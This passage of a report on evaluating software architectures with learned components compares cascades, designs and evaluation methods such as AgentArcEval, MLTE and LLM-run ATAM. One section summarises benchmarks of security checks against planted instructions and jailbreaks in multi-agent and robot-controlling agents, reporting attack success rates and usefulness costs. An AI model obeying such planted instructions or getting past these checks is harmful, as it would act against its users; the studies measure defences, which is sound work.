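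The costs are based on average response times of 47 and 142 milliseconds, so they also reflect speed. With the cascade, the average query takes about 123 milliseconds, but a query that needs both models takes about 190. More than half of the users would therefore wait longer than with the large model alone.

A cascade can avoid part of the cost of running both models by predicting whether the small model will succeed before that model writes an answer. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) makes this prediction from the small model's internal activity. On mathematics questions, its cascade matched the larger model's 91.2% accuracy at 17% lower cost.

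Routing only the hard requests to a large model saves less when those requests are also long. Elbakoury and colleagues calculate that if the large model costs 25 times as much as the small one and receives 2% of requests, routing cuts the cost by a factor of 16.9 compared with sending every request to the large model. If those requests are 100 times as long as the others, the factor falls to 1.46. A hundredfold difference in length is extreme, but it shows why an architect should count tokens as well as requests.

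The cost of errors can cancel the remaining savings. *Economic Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) assigned a price to each error and found that a single large model generally beat a cascade once an error cost more than $0.10. One cascade, whose first model was itself very large, still did better in most scenarios, even with errors priced at up to $10,000. The insurer would have to test its own pair of models, since a misrouted letter costs it far more than ten cents.

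### With and without checks

*MAS-Guard* (Kachuee, Htut and colleagues, 2026) tested single language-model agents and groups of them on six benchmarks, with and without security checks. Some checks were fixed rules, such as which agent may contact which, and others used a separate language model to look for planted instructions. The checks reduced the attack success rate by 71.5% to 86.3%, depending on the model behind the agents.

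The agents also had to remain useful on harmless tasks. Their success rate had to stay at or above the lower end of the 95% interval for the unguarded system, and it did. This criterion is more lenient when there are fewer tasks. If unguarded agents complete 80% of tasks, guarded ones can fall to 71% and still pass on a benchmark with 100 tasks, but only to 77% on one with 1,000.

*Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (2026) found a clearer loss of usefulness in agents that control robots. Without checks, the agent completed 61.87% of safe tasks. The check that interfered least reduced this to 59.20%, while one that raised a false alarm on 26.76% of safe tasks reduced it to 45.15%. Another check made the agent about 20 times slower. One made it slightly faster, probably because blocked tasks ended early. Latency comparisons should therefore include only completed tasks.

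The delay depends mainly on whether rules or language models do the checking. In *Autonomous Topology Mutation* (2026), a rule-based check on an agent's memory raised p99 latency from 23 to 352 microseconds, a 15-fold increase that no customer would notice. The language models in *GuardrailAgent* (2026) take an average of 6.8 seconds to check the input and 3.6 seconds to check the output. At $2 per million input tokens and $12 per million output tokens, they would also add about five cents to every request. The insurer should therefore use rules wherever it can write them.

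### When neither design dominates

One design dominates another if it is at least as good on every attribute and better on at least one. Walser and colleagues found that this can depend on the documents. They compared a model that looks at page images with a text model of similar size that receives the extracted text:

| Documents | Page images | Extracted text |
|---|---|---|
| Registration forms | 65.6% of fields right, 12.2 mWh per page | 56.1%, 19.5 mWh |
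| Contracts | 70.1%, 8.1 mWh | 75.4%, 5.0 mWh |

Images use less energy and get more fields right on forms, while text does better on both measures for contracts. For a mixture, weighted averages suggest that images use less energy once forms make up about 30% of the material, and get more fields right above about 36%. Between those shares, images use less energy but text gets more fields right. Sending each kind of document to the design that suits it would work better than using either design for everything, provided that telling the documents apart takes little energy.

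If no design is best on every attribute, the architect can set limits first and then choose the cheapest design that meets them. Patel and colleagues demonstrate this with an invented workload of 100,000 cheques a month. They require an F1 of at least 0.85, usable output for 99% of documents, a 95th-percentile latency of at most 5 seconds, and processing on the company's own servers. Only one small model meets all four limits, and it costs $23,800 in the first year. The most accurate model has an F1 of 0.985 but takes 8.2 seconds on the assumed hardware.

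They add that without the rule about servers, a design based on GPT-4.1 would win at $11,600. But that design has a latency of 25 seconds in their table, five times the limit, so it would still fail.

### Two designs for the letters

Suppose the insurer wants to replace both the reader and the router. Design A sends every scanned page to one large model. Design B is a cascade whose small model handles 70% of letters and passes on the rest. Some customers photograph a letter in the insurer's app and wait for a reply, so the insurer sets a limit on the 95th percentile of response times. The team runs both designs on the same 1,000 letters:

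| | Design A | Design B | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letters right | 95.6% | 94.8% | At least 93% |
| Average time | 5.0 seconds | 4.1 seconds | None |
| 95th percentile of time | 9 seconds | 11 seconds | At most 10 seconds |
| Cost per letter | $0.040 | $0.021 | None |

In design B, the small model processes every letter, which takes 2 seconds and costs $0.004. It passes 30% of the letters to the large model. These are harder than average, and each takes another 7 seconds and costs another $0.056. The average time is therefore 2 + 0.3 × 7 = 4.1 seconds, and the average cost is 0.004 + 0.3 × 0.056, or about $0.021. Nearly all of the slowest letters go through both models, so the small model adds 2 seconds to design A's 9 seconds.

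A is better on accuracy and tail latency, and B on average time and cost, so neither design dominates. A's lead in accuracy is uncertain. Only A was right on 30 letters and only B on 22. The standard error of the difference is about √(30 + 22) / 1,000, or 0.72 percentage points. The 95% interval runs from B being 0.6 points better to A being 2.2 points better. If the true difference is 0.8 points, the team would need about 6,400 letters for an 80% chance of detecting it.

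This uncertainty also affects the total cost. If each mistake costs $2 to repair, a letter costs 12.8 cents with A and 12.5 cents with B. Across the interval for accuracy, B could be from 3.1 cents cheaper to 2.5 cents more expensive per letter, so this test doesn't show which design costs less overall.

The test gives much clearer evidence about the time limit. Design B took more than 10 seconds on 70 of the 1,000 letters, and the limit allows 50, or 5%. The 95% interval for its share of slow letters is 5.4% to 8.6%, so B very probably breaches the limit.

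A weighted total can hide this breach. Suppose a manager scores each attribute from 0 to 100 and gives accuracy a weight of 50%, 95th-percentile time 20% and cost 30%. The accuracy score is the percentage of letters right. The time score falls linearly from 100 at zero seconds to 0 at 20 seconds, and the cost score falls linearly from 100 at $0 to 0 at $0.05. Design B then scores 73.8 and design A scores 64.8, because B's low cost more than makes up for the points it loses on time. If the cost score reached 0 at $0.50 instead, A would score 86.4 and B 85.1 with the same weights and measurements.

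The insurer should therefore apply the limits first, which rules out B for the app. Starting both models at the same time would bring B's slowest letters back to about 9 seconds, but B would then cost $0.044 per letter, more than A. The insurer could use A for the app and keep B as a candidate for the ordinary post, where nobody is waiting for a reply.

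## Which evaluation methods can a team use, and what shows that they work?

The insurer picked its own measures and limits when it compared designs A and B. A team that wants more guidance can follow one of the several methods now published for systems with learned components. There is little evidence that any of them finds problems a competent team would otherwise miss.

### AgentArcEval

*AgentArcEval* (Lu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) adapts ATAM to agents built on large language models. The group, which includes Rick Kazman, one of ATAM's creators, reviewed 119 studies of architecture evaluation and concluded that no existing method suits agents without changes.

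The Architecture Tradeoff Analysis Method (ATAM) relies on the system having a fixed structure, which an agent that chooses its own steps doesn't have. Users give such an agent only a broad goal, such as "settle this claim", so evaluators also need to judge how it handles a vague goal and whether anyone can see what it is doing.

The agent also makes trade-offs while it runs, such as between cost and convenience. The architect can only set limits, like a spending cap or a rule for handing over to a human, so Lu and colleagues treat these guardrails as the architect's main means of control. Risks can change after launch because the agent learns from feedback and may switch tools. Existing methods offered no ready-made scenarios about how an agent's parts affect one another.

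The argument about changing structures applies less to many of the agents that companies ran in 2025. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) studied 20 deployed agents in depth and found that 16 followed a workflow developers had laid out in advance. ATAM evaluators could trace a scenario through most of those in the usual way.

AgentArcEval has ten steps:

1. Clarify the agent's goals with the project team.
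2. Review the regulations, standards and policies that apply.
3. Derive requirements for quality and for guardrails, each with a measure.
4. Go through the architecture with its designers.
5. At design time, write scenarios for the situations in which the agent will work.
6. Rank the scenarios by importance, risk and relevance to the goals.
7. Analyse the architecture against them and record risks and trade-offs.
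8. Recommend improvements.
9. At runtime, monitor the agent for new risks.
10. Update and re-rank the scenarios, then repeat steps 7 and 8.

For step 5, the team can start from a catalogue of eleven general scenarios. Lu and colleagues admitted a scenario only if the situation had occurred with a deployed agent and fitted the usual six-part form. The table leaves out the source, environment and artefact:

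| Attribute | Stimulus | Response | Response measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | A user sets a goal, or the agent suggests one | Achieves the goal | Accuracy relative to what the user expected |
| Adaptability | Feedback from a user or an automatic evaluator | Updates its memory | Share of successful updates, time to adapt |
| Efficiency | A request that resembles earlier ones | Reuses earlier results | Response time, cost |
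| Privacy | Sensitive data arrives | Anonymises or encrypts it | Share of sensitive data protected |
| Security | An attack or an attempt at unauthorised access | Blocks it, isolates affected tools, alerts someone | Time to detect a vulnerability, time to recover |
| Fairness | A biased result | Detects and corrects the bias | Detection rate, correction rate |
| Availability | A tool fails or data is faulty | Retries, switches tools or asks a human | Share of exceptions resolved, recovery time, uptime |
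| Observability | Someone requests a live diagnosis | Logs each step | Detail and completeness of the logs |
| Transparency | Someone asks how a result came about | Explains it and discloses that it comes from AI | Share of users who understand, time taken |
| Safety | An event that could lead to harm | Refuses, stops or falls back to a safe mode | Share of threats detected and of unsafe events avoided |
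| Contestability | A user disputes a decision | Explains it and allows a human review | Time to resolve, share of disputes that lead to a correction |

The catalogue contains no thresholds, so each team has to add its own.

### The Luna tax assistant

Lu and colleagues tried the method on Luna, an assistant for Australian tax professionals. Luna searches legislation and private rulings, which show how the law applies in practice, and a language model (GPT-4o at the time) writes a recommendation with references. The evaluators worked with Luna's architects, developers and product managers, and reviewed Australia's voluntary AI safety standard. Together they chose seven of the eleven attributes:

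| Attribute | Priority | Target | Main change to the design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | High | 95% accuracy in giving relevant answers, 95% correct references | Store each question in a ruling separately, and re-rank search results |
| Transparency | High | 95% of users understand the explanation, 95% correct references | List every legal source and the model version |
| Contestability | High | All disputed cases resolved within 48 hours | Track what happens to each complaint |
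| Privacy | High | 99% of sensitive data filtered | Filter data in all components, where the old design filtered only the user's prompt |
| Adaptability | Medium | 99% of valid feedback leads to a correct update | Add a memory for feedback |
| Efficiency | Medium | Under one second for questions answered before | Reuse stored answers if the law has not changed |
| Observability | Medium | All queries, answers and feedback logged | Add logging across all components |

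The analysis also records options the team rejected. Luna collects new rulings weekly because daily collection would cost more. The team rejected a knowledge graph, a database of entities and their relationships, because it would be too expensive to keep up to date. It accepted the re-ranking step to improve accuracy, even though the step makes answers slower and more expensive.

Some of these decisions interact. Before Luna reuses a stored answer, it has to check within the one-second limit that the law hasn't changed. Its copy of the rulings may be a week old, and the team collected the legislation only once because it saw no later updates. If Luna checks against its own copy, it will miss a new law, which an evaluator should record as a risk. Leaving out security is also hard to justify for a system that handles clients' financial data.

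The case shows that a team can carry out the method and produce concrete design changes. But it ends with a revised design and reports no measurement of whether Luna met any target. Two authors work for the company that makes Luna, which gave the evaluators good access but also an interest in a favourable result. Nobody ran ordinary ATAM on the same system for comparison. The original design had no support for adaptability, efficiency or observability, and evaluators using an older method might well have noticed gaps that large.

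### What the 95% target leaves open

Luna's accuracy scenario has all six parts, but two testers could still disagree about whether Luna meets the target. In the scenario, a tax professional asks during tax season about capital gains tax on the sale of a rental property, and Luna retrieves the latest rules and answers.

They might disagree about which population of questions the 95% covers, because the scenario describes only one question. Luna's team planned to take test questions from the tax office's public forum, then add complex ones from experts and more generated by a language model. Suppose Luna answers 98% of routine questions and 83% of complex ones correctly. If a fifth of the test questions are complex, it scores 95.0% and passes. But if half of the questions professionals ask are complex, because they tend to seek help with hard cases, it answers 90.5% correctly in use.

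The scoring is also unclear. An answer can be relevant, because it discusses the right rule, and still get the tax wrong.

The scenario also doesn't specify a number of runs. Suppose Luna answers 90% of questions correctly every time and gets each of the others right half the time. Its average accuracy is 95%, but it answers only 90.3% of questions correctly in all five of five runs, so two advisers who ask the same question may get different advice.

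Finally, the target has no confidence level. If the testers use 200 questions and require at least 190 correct answers, an assistant with a true rate of 93% passes about 17% of the time. For 95% confidence that the true rate is at least 95%, Luna has to get at least 196 of the 200 right.

A testable version could read: "Take a random sample of 200 questions that tax professionals asked Luna last season, and ask Luna each one five times. Two independent tax advisers must find all five answers correct, with correct references, for at least 196 questions." This is much stricter than the original. Luna's team might reasonably prefer a lower threshold, but it would then know what it was giving up.

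### A checklist for architects

Bucaioni, Kazman and Pelliccione (2025) offer a much quicker method in *A Checklist of Quality Concerns for Architecting ML-Intensive Systems*. An architect who knows the design answers 40 questions in 16 subcategories and gets a list of gaps. One question is whether the team has tests that monitor changes in the inputs, and another is whether it can separate the business rules cleanly from the learned components. Most questions also have a grade for how specific they are to machine learning.

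The questions vary in usefulness. A team can answer "Are high cohesion and low coupling important?" without checking whether its design has either. Nearly every team would have to answer no when asked whether it has complete information about a learned component's uncertainty at design time. A yes may also be uninformative. The insurer could truthfully say that it monitors its inputs even if its alarm went off only when 40% of letters were handwritten.

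Bucaioni and colleagues refined the list through interviews with experts. In a workshop, 25 practising architects then rated how important each item was and how well they achieved it. This is good evidence that architects recognise the concerns, but it doesn't show whether teams with the list build better systems than teams without it.

### MLTE

MLTE (Machine Learning Test and Evaluation, pronounced "melt") is a process with a Python package for testing learned models. It produces a report with evidence on whether the model meets each requirement. *MLTEing Models* (Maffey, Cruickshank and colleagues, 2023) describes a process in which the developers and the people who will use the model first agree on an accuracy goal, and the developers revise the model until it meets that goal. Both sides then negotiate the other requirements, such as robustness, fairness and running costs. For each requirement,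 the developers write a measurement, which produces a result, and a validator, which checks whether the result is within the acceptable range. According to *MLTE* (Derr, 2026), a talk from the Software Engineering Institute, a form called the Negotiation Card records the discussions.

*Using Quality Attribute Scenarios for ML Model Test Case Generation* (Brower-Sinning, Lewis and colleagues, 2024) added a way to turn scenarios into tests. The stimulus and its source determine the test data, the response and its measure determine the pass condition, and the environment determines the setting. For the insurer, "a customer sends a coffee-stained letter on a stormy day" would become a set of stained scans, a minimum share that the model must read correctly, and a heavy load on the server. The artefact is always the model, so the insurer would need other tests for the whole service.

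The main example is an app that identifies flowers in a botanical garden. The model has to be at least 90% accurate in every section of the garden and use no more than 30% of the processor on a cheap device. It must also recognise blurred photographs as often as sharp ones, based on a significance test at the 5% level.

That last condition has a flaw that other teams could easily copy. As it would usually be read, the model fails only if the test finds a significant difference, so a small test is easy to pass. Suppose the model recognises 90% of sharp photographs and 80% of blurred ones. With 50 of each, it would pass about 70% of the time. With 1,000 of each, a model that lost only three percentage points would fail more often than not. The team should decide how large a loss it can accept, say three points, and require 95% confidence that the real loss is smaller. A model whose real loss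 is below the limit would then be more likely to pass a larger test.

Maffey and colleagues acknowledged in 2023 that they had not yet evaluated MLTE empirically. By 2024, several teams in one organisation had adopted it, after many of their models had failed during integration, testing or operation. Brower-Sinning and colleagues report that users found it uncovered more requirements and caught failures before production. This is the closest any of these methods comes to field evidence, but it consists of users' impressions collected by the tool's developers, and the paper gives no count of failures before and after adoption. Some of the same researchers later wrote the 2026 quality model for components, which a team could use as a list of qualities to negotiate.

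### Matching metrics to an agent's parts

Suppose the insurer's agent settles 90% of claims correctly. The team can't tell from that figure whether the failures come from bad plans, the wrong tools or forgotten details. In *Toward Architecture-Aware Evaluation Metrics for LLM Agents*, Souza and Machado (2026) propose identifying the behaviour that each of the agent's components produces, then choosing a metric for that behaviour. Their method uses a description of the agent and logs of its steps to produce a set of metrics that existing tools can calculate. For instance, the team might measure whether the planner's plans are consistent and how often the part that runs tools picks the right one.

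The idea is sensible but untested. For the insurer, it would complement the test of rerunning a failed letter with a correct transcript. The three-page paper lists better diagnosis among its contributions, but Souza and Machado have only planned the evaluation. They intend to evaluate the same open-source agents twice, once with ordinary success rates and once with their own choice of metrics, and compare how well each approach identifies the component that failed. Most of the other methods have no such controlled comparison planned.

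### ATAM and SAAM run by language models

Cost is one reason teams skip architecture evaluation. In *Agents as Architecture Evaluators*, Kakran, Miryala and Vaidyanathan (2026) use estimates of three to four person-weeks, or roughly $5,000 to $10,000, for an ATAM evaluation. They built a group of language-model agents that does the work for less than 50 cents.

The researchers needed human evaluations for comparison, so they searched for published case studies and found 39 with enough detail, 18 using ATAM and 21 using SAAM. A language model separated what the evaluators in each paper knew beforehand from what they concluded. Two researchers checked the results against the papers and found that the model had missed scenarios in seven cases and invented minor details in two.

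The agents saw only the first part. One played the customer, one the manager, one the architect and one the evaluation team. They worked by reading and editing a shared file, and a fixed program controlled whose turn it was. For example, the manager might propose a scenario with no downtime during major updates, and the architect would reject it if the design made that impossible.

Kakran and colleagues ran all the cases with three models. Two of the authors rated the reports from 1 to 5, and so did a language model, Gemini 3 Flash. Completeness here means how far a report covered the critical risks that the human evaluators had found:

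| Method | Model | Relevance (authors) | Relevance (model judge) | Completeness (authors) | Completeness (model judge) | Conciseness (authors) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAAM | Gemini 3 Flash | 4.4 | 3.7 | 3.7 | 3.2 | 4.5 |
| SAAM | DeepSeek v3.2 | 4.3 | 3.9 | 3.8 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| SAAM | Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 3.9 | 4.5 | 3.9 | 4.2 | 3.0 |
| ATAM | Gemini 3 Flash | 4.5 | 4.4 | 3.5 | 3.6 | 4.4 |
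| ATAM | DeepSeek v3.2 | 4.1 | 4.3 | 3.2 | 3.3 | 3.9 |
| ATAM | Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 4.2 | 4.6 | 3.6 | 4.3 | 3.2 |

The paper's summary gives ratings of 4.5 for relevance and 3.9 for completeness, but no single configuration achieved both. Gemini with ATAM scored 4.5 for relevance, and Claude with SAAM scored 3.9 for completeness. The summary also gives a time of under five minutes. Every configuration met this except Claude with SAAM, which took six and a half minutes.

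For SAAM, the authors and the model judge ranked the three models on relevance in opposite orders. A team that relied only on the judge would have chosen the model the authors ranked last.

The agents listed more risks than the human teams had, but the serious ones were hard to find among trivial ones such as mismatched software dependencies. Sometimes the extra items were useful. For a missile-defence simulation called Wargame 2000, Claude's list included the question of how long realistic simulations would take, which was missing from the human report.

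Several things made the comparison easier for the agents than real work would be. They received tidy summaries written by people who already knew the evaluation's outcome, and the ATAM inputs included candidate scenarios. Kakran and colleagues call this a best case. The models may also have been trained on the published reports. There was little word-for-word overlap, which is evidence against copying, but a model could still have drawn on findings from its training data. The raters had also built the system they were rating. However, stronger models have since replaced all three, so a repeat might produce better results.

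Kakran and colleagues recommend using the agents to write a first draft, which a human architect then prunes and turns into recommendations, and this evidence seems to support that. They did not choose the cases for having learned components, so the insurer would still have to add questions about test data, run-to-run variation and drift.

### What teams do in practice

Few teams seem to use any formal method. Besides its 20 case studies, *Measuring Agents in Production* surveyed 306 practitioners, 86 of whom worked on agents in production or pilot use. Van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues (2026), in *Results-Actionability Gap*, interviewed 19 people who build products on language models, in fields such as health care and law. The counts are small, and many respondents skipped questions:

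| Practice | *Measuring Agents in Production* | Van der Maden and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Human review | 23 of 31 | 15 of 19 consult experts |
| Automated checks | 16 of 31 use a model as judge, 13 of 31 use rules | 13 of 19 |
| Feedback from users | Common among teams without a test set | 17 of 19 |
| A fixed set of test tasks with expected outputs | 5 of 20 | Not counted |
| Repeated runs | Not counted | Not counted |

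The abstract's claim that 74% of deployed agents depend "primarily" on human evaluation is based on 23 of 31 respondents. They could select several methods, so the figure shows how many use human evaluation, not how many rely on it most. The sample was not random, as it came from conferences, an online course and professional networks. Even a random sample of this size would give a 95% confidence interval of about 57% to 86%.

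Neither study has a category for repeating runs, so we can't tell how many teams would notice the difference between the steady router and the erratic one. Examples of whole-system testing are easier to find. Van der Maden and colleagues chose people who assess complete products, including the interface and the document search. The case-study teams without test sets try out versions on users and monitor them in production. But few teams have a fixed test of the whole system that they can repeat after a change.

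Twelve of the 19 interviewees begin with "vibe checks", in which someone tries the product and forms an impression. Van der Maden and colleagues defend these as a necessary response to unpredictable models, and some interviewees turned their impressions into explicit criteria. Someone who reads 30 replies may well notice a fault that nobody had thought to measure, but they cannot tell 93% accuracy from 95%.

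Many interviewees also had results they could not use, because they knew that the product had failed but not whether the prompt, the retrieved documents or the model was at fault. One avoided this by starting from the outcomes to prevent, deriving requirements from them, and tying every test to a requirement, so that a failed test showed what needed fixing. A scenario-based evaluation would have produced something close to this.

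Two other studies suggest that many teams have nobody whose job is evaluation. *AlphaEval* (2026) surveyed 27 AI product companies and found that 70.4% left testing to developers as a side task, 25.9% had no explicit criteria, and 63% had little confidence that a model update improved the product. *In-IDE Toolkit for Developers of AI-Based Features* (2026) reports interviews with eight engineers. Those without a background in machine learning often released a prototype after checking it by hand, then waited for user feedback and production data. Such teams probably can't carry out a method that takes weeks of workshops, and even a short checklist and 200 labelled examples would be a large improvement.

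### What a fair trial would measure

Apart from the study of automated ATAM and SAAM, none of this work compares a method with an alternative, and none counts failures in the resulting systems. The work on MUDD, the Bayesian-network method for comparing designs, does neither.

A fair trial would give the same designs to several teams and randomly assign each team to a method or to an ordinary design review of the same length. People who don't know which method a team used would then score both the share of real problems that the team found and the share of its reported problems that were real. The second score is needed because a team can find nearly all the real problems by reporting every possible one. If a design has ten real problems, a team that reports 30 risks and catches six finds more than a team that reports 12 and catches five, but its readers have to dismiss 24 false alarms instead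 of seven. The trial should also weight problems by the harm they cause, record the hours spent, and check whether two teams using the same method on the same design agree.

It is hard to know a design's real problems. If a team finds a risk and the developers fix it, the failure never happens, and the warning looks like a false alarm. Researchers could instead plant faults in a design, or use the early designs of systems whose later failures are on record. If the evaluator is a language model, those records would have to be newer than its training data.

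Such a trial would take a lot of work. Suppose a method finds 60% of planted problems and an ordinary review finds 45%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, each group needs about 170 problems if the results are independent. Results from the same team are not independent, because a good team finds more problems overall. With ten problems per design and a correlation of 0.1 within a team, each group needs about 33 teams. At three and a half person-weeks per evaluation, the trial would take about 230 person-weeks, which may explain why nobody has run one for ATAM-style methods. Comparing automated evaluators with one another would cost less than a dollar per run.

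Finding problems is only useful if the system then improves, so the trial should track some of the systems once they are in use. For the insurer, the trial would count wrong payments and misrouted letters per thousand over six months. It should also check whether the evaluators' stated confidence is accurate. Of the requirements they declared met with 95% confidence, about 95% or more should turn out to be met.

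The insurer can do a small version of this itself by keeping the list of risks from each evaluation and checking, whenever the service fails, whether the failure was on the list. After 20 failures, it would have a rough idea of what its evaluations miss.
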